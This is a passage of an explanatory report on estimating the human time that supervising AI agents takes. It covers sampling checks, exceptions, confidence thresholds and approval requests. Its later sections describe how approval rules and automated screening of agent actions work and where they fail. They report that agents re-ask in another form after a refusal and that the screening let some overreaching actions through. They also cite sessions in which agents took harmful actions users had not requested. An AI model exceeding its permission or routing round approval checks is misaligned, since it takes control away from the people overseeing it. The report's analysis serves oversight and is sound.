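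The known vendors get a weight of 1,500 × 0.0705 = 106 and the new vendors 400 × 0.218 = 87. The known vendors' invoices are much more uniform, but there are so many of these invoices that they receive 55% of the checks, or 52 of the 95. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) points out that the formula seldom gives whole numbers, but rounding 52.1 to 52 does no harm here.

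| Checks on known / new vendors | Loss prevented | Upper bound for known vendors if their checks are clean | Typical error in the estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 20 (5% of each) | $175 | 3.9% | 1.2 points |
| 52 / 43 (Neyman) | $354 | 5.6% | 1.0 points |
| 20 / 75 (targeted) | $604 | 13.9% | 1.3 points |
| 0 / 95 | $760 | none | no estimate |

The last column is the standard error, calculated from the example's assumed error rates. The true overall rate in the example is 1.4%, so one week's sample gives a poor estimate under any split, and the company would have to combine several weeks. Keeping 20 checks on known vendors costs the company $156 a week in losses that the bookkeeper could have prevented by checking other invoices. Without those 20 checks, the company would have no information about four-fifths of its ordinary invoices.

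The two purposes conflict less if the company wants to estimate how much money it loses rather than how many invoices are wrong. *S* is then the standard deviation of the loss, which gives the $200 errors more weight. Neyman allocation assigns 22 checks to known vendors and 73 to new ones, almost the same as the targeted split.

Strata whose items take longer to check should get a smaller share of the checks. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, divides each stratum's *N* × *S* by the square root of the cost per check, measured here in minutes. If an invoice from a new vendor took eight minutes to check instead of two, new vendors' share of the checks would fall from 45% in the original calculation to 29%.

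Neyman allocation requires error rates that a company may not know yet, but the company loses little precision if it starts by checking the same percentage of every stratum. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. They sorted answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 into strata by the model's stated confidence, which was often too high but still useful for forming groups. Over 5,000 repeated samples of 200 checks each, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points for proportional sampling and 2.41 for Neyman allocation based on the true variances. Checking the same number of answers from every stratum raised the error to 4.56 points, because many checks went to strata that contained few answers.

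Choi and colleagues also asked whether a second AI model could save human checks by judging the answers itself. People still have to check some of its verdicts to learn how often it accepts a correct answer (*s*) and a wrong one (*α*). If it accepts a share *q* of all answers, the true share of correct answers is

(*q* − *α*) ÷ (*s* − *α*)

When *s* and *α* are close, small errors in measuring them cause large errors in the result. Of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, only six would have needed fewer human checks than direct sampling, even under favourable assumptions. On a second test, which included images, none would have. One judge gave the right verdict 84% of the time and would still have required four times as many human checks as direct sampling. High accuracy can tell you little about a judge when most answers are correct. A judge that accepted all 1,900 invoices would be right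 98.6% of the time but catch none of the errors. A better judge could still help the bookkeeper find suspicious invoices, which is a different task from estimating the error rate.

### Why every stratum keeps some random checks

The table's most profitable option, checking no invoices from known vendors, relies on a past estimate of their error rate (0.5%), which can go out of date. A vendor may change its invoice layout, or a model update may change how the agent reads dates. If nobody checks these invoices, nobody will notice any resulting errors, and the vendors' risk score will stay low because there is no new evidence to raise it.

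If a new layout raised the error rate for known vendors to 10%, the expected loss from them would rise from $375 to $7,500 a week, well above the $4,000 from new vendors. With 20 random checks and an 80% detection rate, the bookkeeper would have an 81% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. If the error rate rose only to 2%, that chance would be 28%, though it would grow with the checks in later weeks.

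Both auditing standards require that every item have a chance of selection. The PCAOB also tells auditors to revise their risk assessments when they find more misstatements than those assessments imply. For the company, this means using recent random checks to recalculate the ranking at regular intervals and after every major change to the agent.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether researchers still understand work that AI has done for them, and it combines the two approaches. Auditors may choose work by importance or by signs of risk, but they should pick some at random or from strata so that they can follow trends. If a quarter of audits would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so the proposal relies more on signs of risk when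 failures are rare.

People who find no errors in a targeted sample learn little about the items it left out. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) makes a related point about auditors who have to generate their own test cases. If they find no failures, that result holds for the mix of cases they generated but may not hold for the cases the system will handle in use.

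Coverage can also fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. If invoices from new vendors increase by 30% and the bookkeeper still checks 75, the share she checks falls from 19% to 14%, a relative drop of 23%. Prove AI describes the same effect but overstates the drop from 30% growth as nearly a third. A single coverage figure for all invoices can hide such a drop, so the company should report the review rate for each stratum.

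### Errors that share a cause

Agents' errors can come in clusters, groups of items that go wrong for the same reason. Unlike a tired clerk, who mistypes a digit here and there, an agent that misreads the tax field on one vendor's invoice probably misreads it on every invoice with that layout. Prove AI gives other examples, such as instructions that fail on all multi-page invoices and errors that begin on a particular date, after a model update.

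Clusters make a sample less informative if the reviewer picks items in groups. Suppose the bookkeeper opens the folders of 15 new vendors and reads five invoices from each. Once she has read one invoice from a vendor, the next four tell her less than four invoices from other vendors would. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the usual measure of this loss, the design effect:

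1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of sampled items per cluster, and *ρ* measures how closely items in a cluster resemble one another. If *ρ* is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering makes no difference. Reading more than one item per cluster adds nothing if *ρ* is 1, because all the items in a cluster are alike. With five invoices per vendor and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 75 checks give about as much information as 25 independent ones. If all 75 are clean, the upper bound is about 11% instead of 4%.

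There is no standard value of *ρ* for agents' errors. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. A misread layout could produce a much higher value, because the same format triggers the same mistake each time. The company can estimate *ρ* from its own checks if it records which vendor each error came from.

If the bookkeeper draws 75 invoices at random from all 400, the upper bound is valid for that week's invoices however the errors cluster. Prove AI is therefore too strict in arguing that sampling arithmetic assumes independent errors. Clustering becomes a problem if she picks invoices by vendor or uses the result to predict a later month with different vendors.

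Limiting the number of checks per cluster reduces the design effect. *EvoCowork* (2026) allowed at most two outputs per task in a human audit of 240 pieces of office work by AI agents. If the bookkeeper read no more than two invoices per vendor, the design effect would fall from 3 to 1.5, and her 75 checks would be as informative as 50 independent ones. She would have to reweight the results, though, because the limit gives invoices from large vendors a smaller chance of selection.

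Checking more invoices at random is a poor way to find a cluster of errors. Suppose the agent misreads all 20 invoices that one known vendor sends each week. If the bookkeeper checks 20 of the 1,500 invoices at random, she has about a 19% chance of noticing the problem. Checking 40 raises her chance to only 35%. If someone tells her that this vendor has changed its layout, checking just one of its invoices gives her an 80% chance.

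When errors share a feature, the FRC suggests identifying every item with that feature and checking them all. Suppose three of the four errors came from one new vendor that sent 12 invoices. Reading the other nine takes 18 minutes. If they are all wrong too, the vendor becomes a stratum of its own with 12 known errors. The other 72 invoices checked from new vendors contained one error, which projects to about five among the 388 invoices those vendors sent. The estimate for all new vendors is then 17 wrong invoices instead of 21, and the bookkeeper has already found 12 of them.

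She must not add the nine extra checks to the random sample. If she did, she would count 13 errors in 84 checks and conclude that 15% of invoices from new vendors were wrong. She also shouldn't dismiss the 12 errors as a fluke, because the FRC lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare cases, after further checks have shown that it doesn't affect the rest of the population.

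### Where to check a long task

An invoice is short enough to check once, at the end. But an agent that builds a website or writes a long report can misunderstand its instructions at the start and waste all the work that follows, so the reviewer has to decide at which stages to check it.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model a task with a fixed number of checks. They assume that the agent drifts further from what the person wants with every stage since the last check, and that later checks take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the best schedule starts with checks close together and never shortens the gaps between them. If reading took no effort, nearly equal gaps would be best. If the effort of reading rises very steeply, all the checks should come at the beginning.

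One experiment compared schedules of three checks in ten-stage tasks. For ten web pages, each schedule's reading load was the sum of the stage numbers at which checks took place. Early checks, after stages 1, 3 and 6, had a load of 10 units and gave an average quality of 7.74 out of 10. Evenly spaced checks, after stages 2, 5 and 8, had a load of 15 and scored 7.56, while late checks, after stages 7, 8 and 9, had a load of 24 and scored 6.58. If each stage's output took two minutes to read, the early schedule would need 20 minutes per page and the late one 48.

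The second test used the related-work sections of 40 research papers. All the schedules with checks scored between 4.86 and 5.06, and the differences among them are within the margin of error. Having no checks scored 3.93. Late checks still required about 60% more reading than checks after stages 1, 4 and 9. The evidence for avoiding late, bunched checks is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing early checks over evenly spaced ones. In both tests, language models played the human reviewer and scored the results, so Luo and Ding measured the amount of text to read rather than anyone's working time.

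The model also assumes that the agent can revise earlier work after each check. If the agent sends an email or makes a payment at stage 4, a check at stage 6 is too late to prevent that action, even if it is well timed for the rest of the task.

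## How much time do the cases that agents hand back take?

Exceptions take the company with three agents 1,470 minutes a week, more than anything except review. For each agent, the time is a product of three numbers:

*E* = *n* × *x* × *h*

The agent receives *n* items in a week. The *exception rate*, *x*, is the share of those items that end up with a person, and the mean *handling time*, *h*, is the average number of minutes people work on each exception. The invoice agent hands back 60 of its 2,000 invoices, a rate of 3%, and at eight minutes each they take 480 minutes. The coding agent's rate is much higher, at 12.5%, but its exceptions take only 150 minutes because it makes 40 changes a week.

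Handling time starts when a person opens the case. It includes finding out what the agent has done, deciding what to do, making phone calls and entering the result. It doesn't include waiting. If the bookkeeper calls the supplier about the 400 chairs on Monday and finishes the invoice on Tuesday, after the supplier has called back, the handling time is the total of her two sessions.

### A few long cases take most of the time

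Of the invoice agent's 60 exceptions, 54 take four minutes each, typically because the bookkeeper only has to look up a missing order number. The other six take 44 minutes each, because the supplier and the warehouse disagree about what arrived. The total is 54 × 4 + 6 × 44 = 480 minutes.

The mean is eight minutes per exception, so multiplying the median of four minutes by the number of exceptions would give only half the true total. The six long cases make up a tenth of the exceptions but take 55% of the time.

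A small sample can easily miss the long exceptions. If the bookkeeper times ten of the 60 exceptions, chosen at random, there is a 32% chance that none is long, and she will estimate 240 minutes. There is a 42% chance that exactly one is long, which gives the correct 480, and a 26% chance that two or more are, which gives at least 720. She would have to time about 216 exceptions, or nearly four weeks' worth, to know the mean to within 20% with 95% confidence. If she can recognise disputed deliveries in the log, it is quicker to count them separately and time a few exceptions of each kind.

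The mean also changes when the agent improves. Suppose an update lets the agent look up half of the missing order numbers itself. Exceptions fall by 45%, from 60 to 33, but the time they take falls by only 23%, from 480 to 372 minutes, because all the disputed deliveries remain. The mean rises from 8 minutes to more than 11. A company that multiplied the new count by the old mean would expect 264 minutes of work, an underestimate of almost two hours.

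### Finding out what the agent did

The person who receives a case that an agent hands back has usually not watched the agent work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. Nobody can follow that much activity live, so people have to reconstruct what the agent did from its log.

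Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured how long a similar task takes. They gave 12 employees of a large technology company the logs and answers of a web-browsing agent and asked whether each answer was correct. With a plain log of actions and screenshots, participants took an average of nearly four minutes (233 seconds) and were right 73% of the time. A timer turned red after five minutes, so some people may have stopped early. The averages ranged from six and a half to almost nine minutes in an earlier study by the same researchers, but that study used different tasks and several kinds of summary, and participants were also explaining their thoughts aloud.

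If reading the log alone takes four minutes, the bookkeeper will need more than four minutes to finish a missing-order case. Two extra minutes of reading on each invoice and support exception would add six hours a week to the company's total. Cases that wait in a queue could also take longer to handle. One participant told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that it was hard to go back to a run he hadn't checked immediately.

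A better display can reduce reading time. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to find facts in agents' logs, such as which files an agent had produced or how long a step had taken. Participants needed 145 seconds per question in a standard viewer and 90 seconds in one the researchers built, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. A case that requires three such facts would take about seven minutes in the standard viewer and four and a half in the new one. The test was small. Its questions also came with hints about where to look, so people handling real cases might be slower with either viewer.

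Long runs are harder to reconstruct because the cause of a problem can lie far back in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 88 of those runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in something like the plan or the task description, so restarting the agent from an earlier point would have repeated the error unless someone found the cause and changed it.

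These positions are approximate. In 59% of the 88 runs, the AI model placed the error within one step of the mistake that earlier human annotators had marked as decisive. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs in which it placed the error later, but did not measure how well its annotations as a whole agree with a person's. The runs were question-answering and programming tests, and a person has much less to read when an invoice agent stops after five steps.

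### Where to set the threshold

Some exceptions are unavoidable, such as an invoice for an order that doesn't exist. Others depend on a chosen confidence threshold. The agent, or a second model that checks its work, gives each answer a confidence score, and every answer below the threshold goes to a person. The time that person spends counts as exception time even if the agent's answer turns out to be right, because the case isn't finished until the person decides.

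For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents. Teams that used a second model as a judge sent the judge's low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

Raising the threshold catches more errors but takes more of people's time. Suppose the company considers handing back another 60 invoices a week, those with the lowest scores among the ones the agent now books alone. At eight minutes each and $40 an hour, each extra invoice costs $5.33 to check. If an error costs $200 and people correct 90% of the errors they are given, handing back a wrong invoice saves $180 on average. The change therefore saves money if more than about 3% of these invoices are wrong. Checking all 60 costs $320, which prevents $1,080 in losses if 10% are wrong but only $108 if 1% are. The company should raise the threshold until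 the error rate in the next group of invoices falls to about 3%.

This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. The share of all cases that end up correct is

*k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

where *k* is the share of cases the agent finishes alone, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *g* is the share of handed-back cases that people get right. Suppose two agents each answer 72 of 100 cases correctly, people get 90% right, and the company wants 81 correct results.

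One agent's scores are useless, so handing back its low-scoring cases is no better than handing back cases at random. People get 90% of cases right and the agent gets 72%, so each case handed back adds 0.18 correct results on average. The company needs nine more correct results, so people must handle 50 cases. The other agent is equally accurate overall, but it gets only nine of its 20 lowest-scoring cases right. People would get 18 of those right, so handing back those 20 cases is enough. At eight minutes a case, the first agent needs 400 minutes of human work and the second needs 160.

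The scores don't have to be accurate as percentages. An agent that reports 95% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong is badly overconfident, but a threshold between the two would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A test with 16 agent systems

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review different agents need to reach the same reliability in *READY or Not*. Most of the researchers were at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or report that the data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. It also had to state its confidence as a percentage.

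Chatrath and colleagues split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On one half, they looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while reaching the target reliability plus a margin of five percentage points. They then applied that threshold to the other half. A system qualified only if the lowest plausible value for its reliability, at 95% confidence, was at or above the target.

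The second half is necessary because a threshold chosen to perform well on one set of cases often does worse on new ones. The 16 systems had 31 targets in total and qualified in 95% of attempts. Without the five-point margin, they would have qualified in 46%.

The table gives the share of held-out cases that went to people for five of the systems.

| System | Accuracy without review | Review at 71% target | Review at 76% target | Review at 80% target |
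|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (failed) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 1.1% (failed) | 10.9% (failed) | 37.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but at the 76% target people would have to review 111 of the 375 cases with Sonnet 5 and 147 with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 60% with GPT-5.4; chance would give 50%.

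The size of the gap depends on the target, and part of it comes from how finely each system grades its confidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, so its threshold moved in large jumps, and it could meet the 76% target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen gave far more reliability than the target required. A company comparing agents should therefore look at several targets.

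With 10.9% of cases reviewed, GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. It did not qualify because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was below the target. It would have needed 32% of cases reviewed to qualify.

The rule can also use information other than the agent's confidence. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "missing data" or "ambiguous" verdict to a person, whatever the agent's confidence, and using the threshold only for the rest. This reduced the share of cases people had to review from 53.0% to 48.9% on average, because those two kinds of verdict were right only about half the time. The invoice company could test a similar rule, such as handing back every invoice from a supplier the agent has not seen before.

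Chatrath and colleagues based these percentages on the assumption that people would correctly resolve 90% of the cases they received, not on observations of human reviewers. When they lowered this to 80%, the mean share of cases under review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5's share rose from 29.6% to 41.6% and GPT-5.4's from 39.2% to 68.8%. The participants who judged a web agent's answers for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were right 73% of the time. Their task was different, but the result is a reason for a company to measure how often its own reviewers are right before it relies on the 90% assumption.

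The results are also measured in cases, not minutes, and Chatrath and colleagues gave every reviewed case the same cost. A good confidence signal may pick out the hardest cases, which could take people longer to review. If the cases Sonnet 5 handed back took a third longer on average than GPT-5.4's, Sonnet 5 would lose its advantage in working time.

### What intervention counts leave out

Published figures on agents that work through long tasks usually describe how often people step in. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 systems for which respondents reported how many steps the agent ran before a person intervened, 68% ran for at most ten and 47% for fewer than five. Pan and colleagues also interviewed teams, who often set such limits to keep their agents reliable.

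Shorter runs leave less to read each time, but people have to step in more often. Suppose a task has 40 steps, each step takes 12 seconds to read, and each intervention takes another two minutes to open the case and decide. Reading all 40 steps takes eight minutes however the task is divided. Stepping in every ten steps means four interventions, which add eight minutes for a total of 16. Stepping in every five steps means eight interventions, which add 16 minutes for a total of 24.

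The number of steps also doesn't measure the exception rate, because a person may intervene to approve an action or check a result when nothing has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and they advise readers to treat the results as evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the typical run today may well be longer.

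OpenAI has newer figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents. Over six months of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed to do the task, not how long the agent ran. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

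The finding is good evidence that people still steer agents through large tasks, but it doesn't show how much time this takes. If 55 out of 100 such tasks had an intervention, the total could be 55 minutes, with a single one-minute reply per task, or 55 hours, with three 20-minute interventions per task. The finding also covers only successful tasks, and researchers may have spent even longer trying to rescue the ones that failed.

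## How much time do approval requests take?

The coding agent at the company with three agents has to ask permission before certain actions, such as changing the customer database. The time this takes people in a week is

*A* = *a* × *s* × (*r* + *t*)

where *a* is the number of actions the agent takes, *s* the share that need permission, *r* the mean time a person spends reading and answering a request, and *t* the mean time that person loses by switching attention to the request and back.

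In the weekly table, this agent needed 15 approvals of five minutes each. Suppose each approval is a series of ten short requests during one code change. The agent takes 3,000 actions a week and 5% of them need permission, which makes 150 requests. At half a minute each, they take 75 minutes, the same as in the table. But if an engineer also loses one minute of attention to each request, they take 150 × 1.5 = 225 minutes, and the company's weekly total rises from 100 hours to 103.

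The minute the engineer loses finding his place in his own code after he clicks "allow" belongs in *A*, because the request caused it. An approval log won't include that minute, since it only records when he clicked.

### Forecasting requests from a log

Every approval request comes from a rule, so a company can use a log of the agent's past actions to forecast how much time the requests from a new rule would take.

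| Type of action (invented) | Actions per week | Permission needed now | Reading time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 1,800 | No | 15 seconds |
| Editing files in the project | 800 | No | 15 seconds |
| Running tests and other commands | 250 | No | 15 seconds |
| Installing packages | 70 | Yes | 15 seconds |
| Changing files outside the project | 50 | Yes | 15 seconds |
| Changing the customer database | 30 | Yes | 90 seconds |

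If the company also required permission for tests and other commands, the 250 extra requests would add 313 minutes a week, increasing approval time from just under four hours to nine. Approving every action would take 63 hours a week, but this figure is only a rough guide because requests would arrive so close together that the engineer would never get back to his own work between them.

A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would produce few requests. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by agents running on its models, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the coding agent would make 24 requests a week. An AI model classified the calls and could not distinguish real actions from tests, so a company should do its own count.

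Such a forecast requires a log that includes actions that don't need approval. Only 20% of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. The forecast can be too low if people refuse many requests, because an agent may respond to a refusal by asking to do the same thing another way.

### What an interruption costs

The minute of lost attention is an assumption, and most experiments have found smaller losses. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people took about half a second longer on the next step of a simple laboratory task after an interruption. In *Multitasking with Alexa* (2019), people took 3.6 seconds to resume copying a text after an interruption involving a voice assistant, and 5.6 seconds to resume rewording one. If the engineer lost 5.6 seconds per request, the 150 requests would take 14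 minutes of his attention instead of 150 minutes.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work*, by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, found that interrupted people lost no time on their main task. The study asked 48 people, mostly students, to answer emails in the role of a personnel manager. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question. Excluding the time spent on the questions, participants finished 12 emails in about 20.5 minutes with interruptions and 22.8 minutes without. They made no more errors when interrupted, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose, but don't know whether anyone could keep this up all day.

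Interruptions can also cause mistakes. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 students repeat a fixed sequence of seven steps and interrupted them to type a few characters. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students lost their place, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. The effect on speed was smaller. An engineer who skips a step in his own work after answering a request may spend far longer dealing with the consequences than he spent on the request.

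None of these experiments tested engineers writing software. Each email took about two minutes to answer, but an engineer may have to keep a large part of a program in mind, and so could well lose more than a few seconds.

Approval requests also don't always interrupt other work, because some people are already watching the agent. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent while it ran, and eleven said they switched to another work task. Time spent watching is still supervision and counts as review. Those who switched often stayed away longer than they intended. Until someone measures how much time its own engineers lose to each request, the company should calculate approval time with both a few seconds and a full minute, which gives a range of about 89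 to 225 minutes.

### How users of a coding agent handle permission

Many people who use coding agents turn approval requests off. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that new users approve each step and therefore seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may also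 have given the agent harder tasks.

If Anthropic is right, users spend less time on approvals and more on review as they gain experience. The study counted interruptions but did not measure how long people watched, so it doesn't show whether total supervision time fell. For example, an engineer who avoided 225 minutes of approvals but watched the agent for four hours would spend 15 minutes more on supervision.

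Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 11% of these stops it asked for approval or confirmation, and in 35% it offered a choice between approaches. Only pauses required by a rule count as approvals.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against requiring people to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The friction is plausible given the 63 hours in the example. The evidence about safety is weaker because the study describes how people supervise agents, not how many harmful actions each method prevents. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals. Its data on users' habits come almost entirely from software work, where people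 can usually test and undo a change, which they can't do with many payments.

Users accept nearly all the requests they get. The share was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. With 97% acceptance, the engineer would refuse four or five of his 150 requests a week, so he would spend about 50 minutes on approval requests for each one he refused. Whether that is a good use of his time depends on whether a refusal typically saves the customer database or a file he could restore in a minute.

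### Why a short approval time is ambiguous

Suppose the log shows that the engineer answers most requests within two seconds. That may be long enough for a package he has approved twenty times before, but he can't have read a 200-line change to the database in that time. He may also read a request properly and still not know what he approved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a command to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine and takes a second to read, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

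Surveys suggest that many requests go unread. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 people who work in software how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. In the survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so thorough code review is little evidence that an engineer reads the requests. People may also be reluctant to admit carelessness, in which case careless approval is more common than these figures suggest.

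The company can learn more by comparing types of request. If people spend the same two seconds on database changes as on package installations, they probably aren't reading either kind of request. A more direct test is to plant an obviously dangerous request. Anthropic did this in an experiment, and paid testers stopped only 14% of the dangerous commands.

At two seconds each, approving 150 requests a week takes five minutes. That may be how long the engineer spent, but proper approval takes longer. A company that bases its staffing on this figure is assuming that engineers will continue to approve requests without reading them.

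### Reducing requests, and where the work goes

The company could reduce its approval time in several ways, but each adds work to other parts of the total. The table includes an assumed minute of lost attention for each interruption.

| Arrangement (invented) | Requests per week | Approval minutes | Terms that may grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 150 | 225 | |
| Risk tiers: permission only for database changes | 30 | 75 | Review, corrections, fixed work |
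| Batching: one batch per code change | 150 in 15 batches | 90 | Corrections |
| Standing permission for files outside the project | 100 | 163 | Corrections |
| Automated first check | 12 | 30 | Exceptions, corrections, fixed work |

With risk tiers, only the riskier types of action need permission. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, lets the agent read files without asking, and also edit files inside the project, because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review the edits later. In the worked example, the new rule removes 80% of the requests but only 67% of the approval time, because the database changes that still need approval take longest to read.

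Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar difference. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those asked to approve every action spent a total of 142 seconds doing so. Others saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged as needing a decision, and they spent 120 seconds, so 44% fewer requests saved only 16% of the time. The ten included all seven actions that went beyond the agent's task, which were probably harder to judge. The groups were small, so the exact saving is uncertain. Participants also had no other work to return to, so the times don't include switching between tasks.

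Risk tiers move some checking to after the agent acts. If an engineer later reviews a quarter of the 120 actions that no longer need permission, at a minute each, that adds 30 minutes of review. Someone also has to keep the list of risky actions up to date, which adds a fixed amount of work.

Batching approval requests reduces the time lost to interruptions but not the time spent reading. It saves 135 minutes if each interruption takes a minute, but only 13 if each takes 5.6 seconds. The agent may have to wait for the batch, and if it keeps working in the meantime, an early mistake can take longer to correct. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end.

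A company can also batch decisions by having people approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests they read plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. If the company counts planning as a separate term, the time spent reading plans belongs in that term.

With standing permission, a person agrees once to a type of action and the agent stops asking. This makes most sense for actions that people can undo. The 50 requests to change files outside the project take 63 minutes a week. If the engineer would have refused 3% of them, standing permission lets through one or two unwanted changes a week. The company still saves time if finding and undoing each one, which counts as a correction, takes less than about 42 minutes. If interruptions waste almost no time, that limit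 is only about eight minutes, so the decision depends heavily on the time lost to interruptions, which is the least certain number in the formula.

Some standing permissions are far too broad for this calculation. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, which in practice permits almost any command. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. These reports show that skipping approval requests can lead to repair work later, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the automatic approvals that caused no trouble.

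Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as proof that a person wants to give standing permission, since people may click "allow" out of fatigue or haste. Letting people choose the rules themselves may not spare them many decisions. In Yan's experiment, one group could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and still had to decide about 11 of the 18 actions themselves.

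An automated first check uses an AI model to judge each action and stops only those that look dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes screening by risk as the only approach that promises both few interruptions and high security, though one still confined to research. Claude Code's auto mode now screens actions in a similar way, and since August it has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans.

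Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. A fast first filter stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions, and a slower second check of the stopped actions reduced this to 0.4%. If these rates held for the coding agent's 3,000 actions and every false alarm went to the engineer, the first filter alone would send him about 255 requests a week, more than he gets now. With both stages he would get 12, which would take him 30 minutes at two and a half minutes each.

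In auto mode, most blocked actions don't reach a person. The agent tries another way, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Each takeover counts as an exception. Maintaining the list of what the check should trust and block is fixed work.

The check also misses some dangerous actions, and people may then have to repair the damage. It let through 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went further than the user wanted. Whether people have more to repair than before depends on how well they read the requests when they approved them manually. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have worked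 on different things, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

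## How can repairs that nobody records be counted?

In the weekly table, people repair 50 of the support agent's tickets, 30 of them silently. To count the silent repairs, the company has to compare records, ask people or watch them, and then estimate how many it still missed.

### How repairs go unrecorded

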